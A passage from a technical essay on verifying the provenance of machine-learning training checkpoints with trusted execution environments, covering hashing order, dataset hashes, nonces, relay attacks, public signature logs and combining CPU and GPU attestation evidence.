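The program should also hash the weights in protected memory before writing them to disk. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes sample code for the training library PyTorch that saves a checkpoint, then generates its hash and stores a signature with it. If a program in a TEE followed the same order and read the file back from disk, an operator who controls the disk could replace the file before the program hashed it, and the signature would then cover the replacement.

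### Data and training code

No binding proves that the training data were what the company said they were. In the PAL\*M system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the evidence contains a hash of the dataset, which a verifier can compare with a reference value from a trusted authority. A match shows that the program read the same bytes the authority measured. It doesn't show that the company had the right to use them, that a label such as "contains no personal data" is true, or that nobody poisoned the records before the authority hashed them. If a private dataset has no outside reference value, the hash only stops the company from later claiming to have used a different one.

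The measurement doesn't show that the training code was correct, either. If the approved code has a bug that makes it skip a tenth of the data, the measurement will still match, and all 720 checkpoints will have valid signatures.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* distinguishes whether stored hashes and checkpoints match what the training produced from whether the provider performed the training calculations honestly. A signature can easily blur the two. Repeating parts of the training would catch a provider who skipped some of the work, but repeating a mistaken method reproduces the mistake, so somebody still has to read and test the code.

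### Nonces

The buyer can't send a nonce during the run because there is no buyer yet. Chantasantitam and colleagues had the same problem, since a verifier of their training evidence may appear only later. They recommend deriving the challenge in the evidence from a timestamp. They still see a use for nonces when a finished model answers queries, to stop a provider from running a query several times and presenting only the best result. They suggest that verifiers publish these nonces with expiration times.

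A training company could also include a published nonce in its evidence. The nonce would show that the machine produced the evidence after the nonce was published, but the company would still need the outside timestamp to show that the evidence existed by t₀. Even together, the nonce and timestamp date only the evidence, and the weights could be older.

### Relay attacks and the machine's owner

Relay attacks target the confidential data that a client sends over a connection. A buyer verifying a checkpoint sends none, so these attacks don't apply. It also doesn't matter who delivered the file, because a copy from a stranger's disk has the same hash and signature as one from the company's website. The signature therefore doesn't need to refer to any TLS session.

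Someone who steals a checkpoint-signing key can sign false checkpoints without relaying anything. During training, connections still need the usual protection if the TEE uses them to download secrets or send evidence to a live verifier.

The buyer still needs to know whose machine signed the file, which is the question diversion attacks raise. The company can solve much of this problem by publishing the signing key under its own name on day 1, with a timestamp. A buyer would then reject a checkpoint signed with a stranger's key, even if the stranger ran the same program.

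That statement identifies whose run it was, but not who had physical access to the machine. An independent endorsement of the machine, such as a TEE Anchor certificate from a data center, would help establish who did. Sakurai argues that such endorsements also reduce the risk of relay attacks, on the assumption that stealing a TEE's private key requires physical access. That assumption rules out software bugs that leak the key, but a checkpoint signer could have such a bug wherever it runs.

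*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the registry of machines, describes a method for tying a confidential virtual machine to a known data center. According to Sakurai, the method depends on a Trusted Platform Module in the host, which takes about 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence, or 300 if the module is virtual. Either time is short enough for hourly checkpoints, but the module is another device that someone might attack.

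Patidar and colleagues use a weaker link, the virtual machine's internet address. Their key broker records the address after the first successful attestation and refuses later requests from any other. This makes it harder for the server's owner to move the virtual machine elsewhere, but if the address changes for an innocent reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible. A buyer could also learn very little from an internet address about who owned the server 18 months earlier. For checkpoints, a signed statement from the machine's owner or the data center is much more useful.

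### Public logs and saved evidence

Checkpoint signing would benefit from two public logs. A log of software releases, like Apple's, would let reviewers examine the signing program during training.

A log of signatures gives each checkpoint a date. It also exposes the two versions of checkpoint 481 from the rollback example, as long as the company logs both and buyers accept only logged checkpoints. The log only has to contain hashes, so it doesn't reveal the weights, but outsiders could learn when the company was training and how often it saved checkpoints.

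A company that wants to hide these details could combine each day's hashes in a Merkle tree and log only the root, but then checkpoints have no independent timestamp until the company logs the root. If the signing key leaks just before that, up to a day's signatures can't be shown to predate the leak, so logging a root every hour is safer.

The archive should contain the raw evidence as well as any verifier's token, so the buyer can recheck the verifier's conclusion. CENSUS advises clients to compare the measurements themselves even when Intel's verification service has returned a signed verdict.

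Some reference values may be impossible to recreate later. In 2025 CENSUS could rebuild one of Intel's signing enclaves from source and get the same measurement. Intel offered no equivalent way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, so verifiers had to trust Intel for its measurement. A company should therefore save the reference values that manufacturers published during the training run, along with proof of where they came from.

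### Joint evidence from CPUs and GPUs

The signing program can run on a CPU, but GPUs do nearly all the calculations in a large training run. On current systems the CPU and the GPU each sign their own evidence, and a relying party has to check both.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an NVIDIA GPU puts a nonce in its report and signs the report with its own attestation key. The GPU derives this key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). CENSUS found that the report covers the GPU's startup software, its hardware settings and the firmware that the driver loads. The report doesn't show that the driver is genuine, and a malicious driver could interfere when the GPU and the virtual machine set up their encrypted session. The CPU's evidence therefore has to cover the driver, for example by including a measurement of the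 disk image that contains it.

Software then joins the two pieces of evidence. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential containers on many machines, treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine. In the platform Patidar and colleagues describe, an outside validator sends each virtual machine a nonce about every 72 minutes. The virtual machine gets a report on its GPUs and places it, with other details of the server, in the user-data field of a new TDX quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so the virtual machine presumably puts a hash there, as Confidential Containers does, and sends the full report separately.

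Checking CPU and GPU evidence together has become more practical since 2025. In April of that year, CENSUS couldn't get Intel's service to do this on Google Cloud, so it had to link the evidence by hand, using a TLS certificate whose hash appeared in the CPU's quote. The client then connected to the server with that certificate and received the GPU's attestation result. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that verifies a TDX quote together with a GPU report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the evidence passes.

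Protection also depends on the type of GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Several H100s therefore have to exchange protected data through the host, which is slower. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. An auditor should ask which GPUs a run used and how they were connected, since "confidential GPU" can mean quite different levels of protection.

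The link between a particular CPU and a particular GPU is still a weak point. PAL\*M relies on the encrypted session that the virtual machine and the GPU set up at startup, which ties later work to the GPU that produced the evidence. But PAL\*M's formal proof assumes this link. The proof doesn't model someone assigning a different GPU, and it excludes physical swaps. The TEE.fail researchers have presented genuine GPU evidence from another computer as their own, so an auditor shouldn't assume the link holds if the company had physical access to its servers.

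PAL\*M's overhead looks manageable on one machine. Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus took 401 minutes without PAL\*M's measurements and 425 minutes with them when the data stayed on disk, an increase of about 6%. With the data in protected memory, the difference was about three seconds. But the test used one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for training across many machines to future work. Each machine could prove which part of the data it used, and a verifier could combine the hashes, but they say that corrupted machines and the added complexity of verification need more study.

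Evidence would also accumulate quickly. A 30-day run on 1,000 servers, each renewing its joint evidence every 72 minutes, would produce 600,000 sets. A training company probably doesn't need to renew the evidence that often, because the launch measurement stays the same. It could collect joint evidence at the start, after each restart and whenever it replaces a GPU, and have the signing program include a hash of the latest set in each checkpoint's signed message.

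A buyer who checks GPU evidence 18 months later needs more than the GPU's report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a chain of five certificates, online requests to NVIDIA for each certificate's revocation status, and separate NVIDIA files listing the expected driver and firmware measurements. The company should save the certificates, NVIDIA's signed revocation responses and the measurement files during the run. If it saves only the report, the buyer will depend on NVIDIA still providing the right files for hardware and drivers that may no longer be in use.
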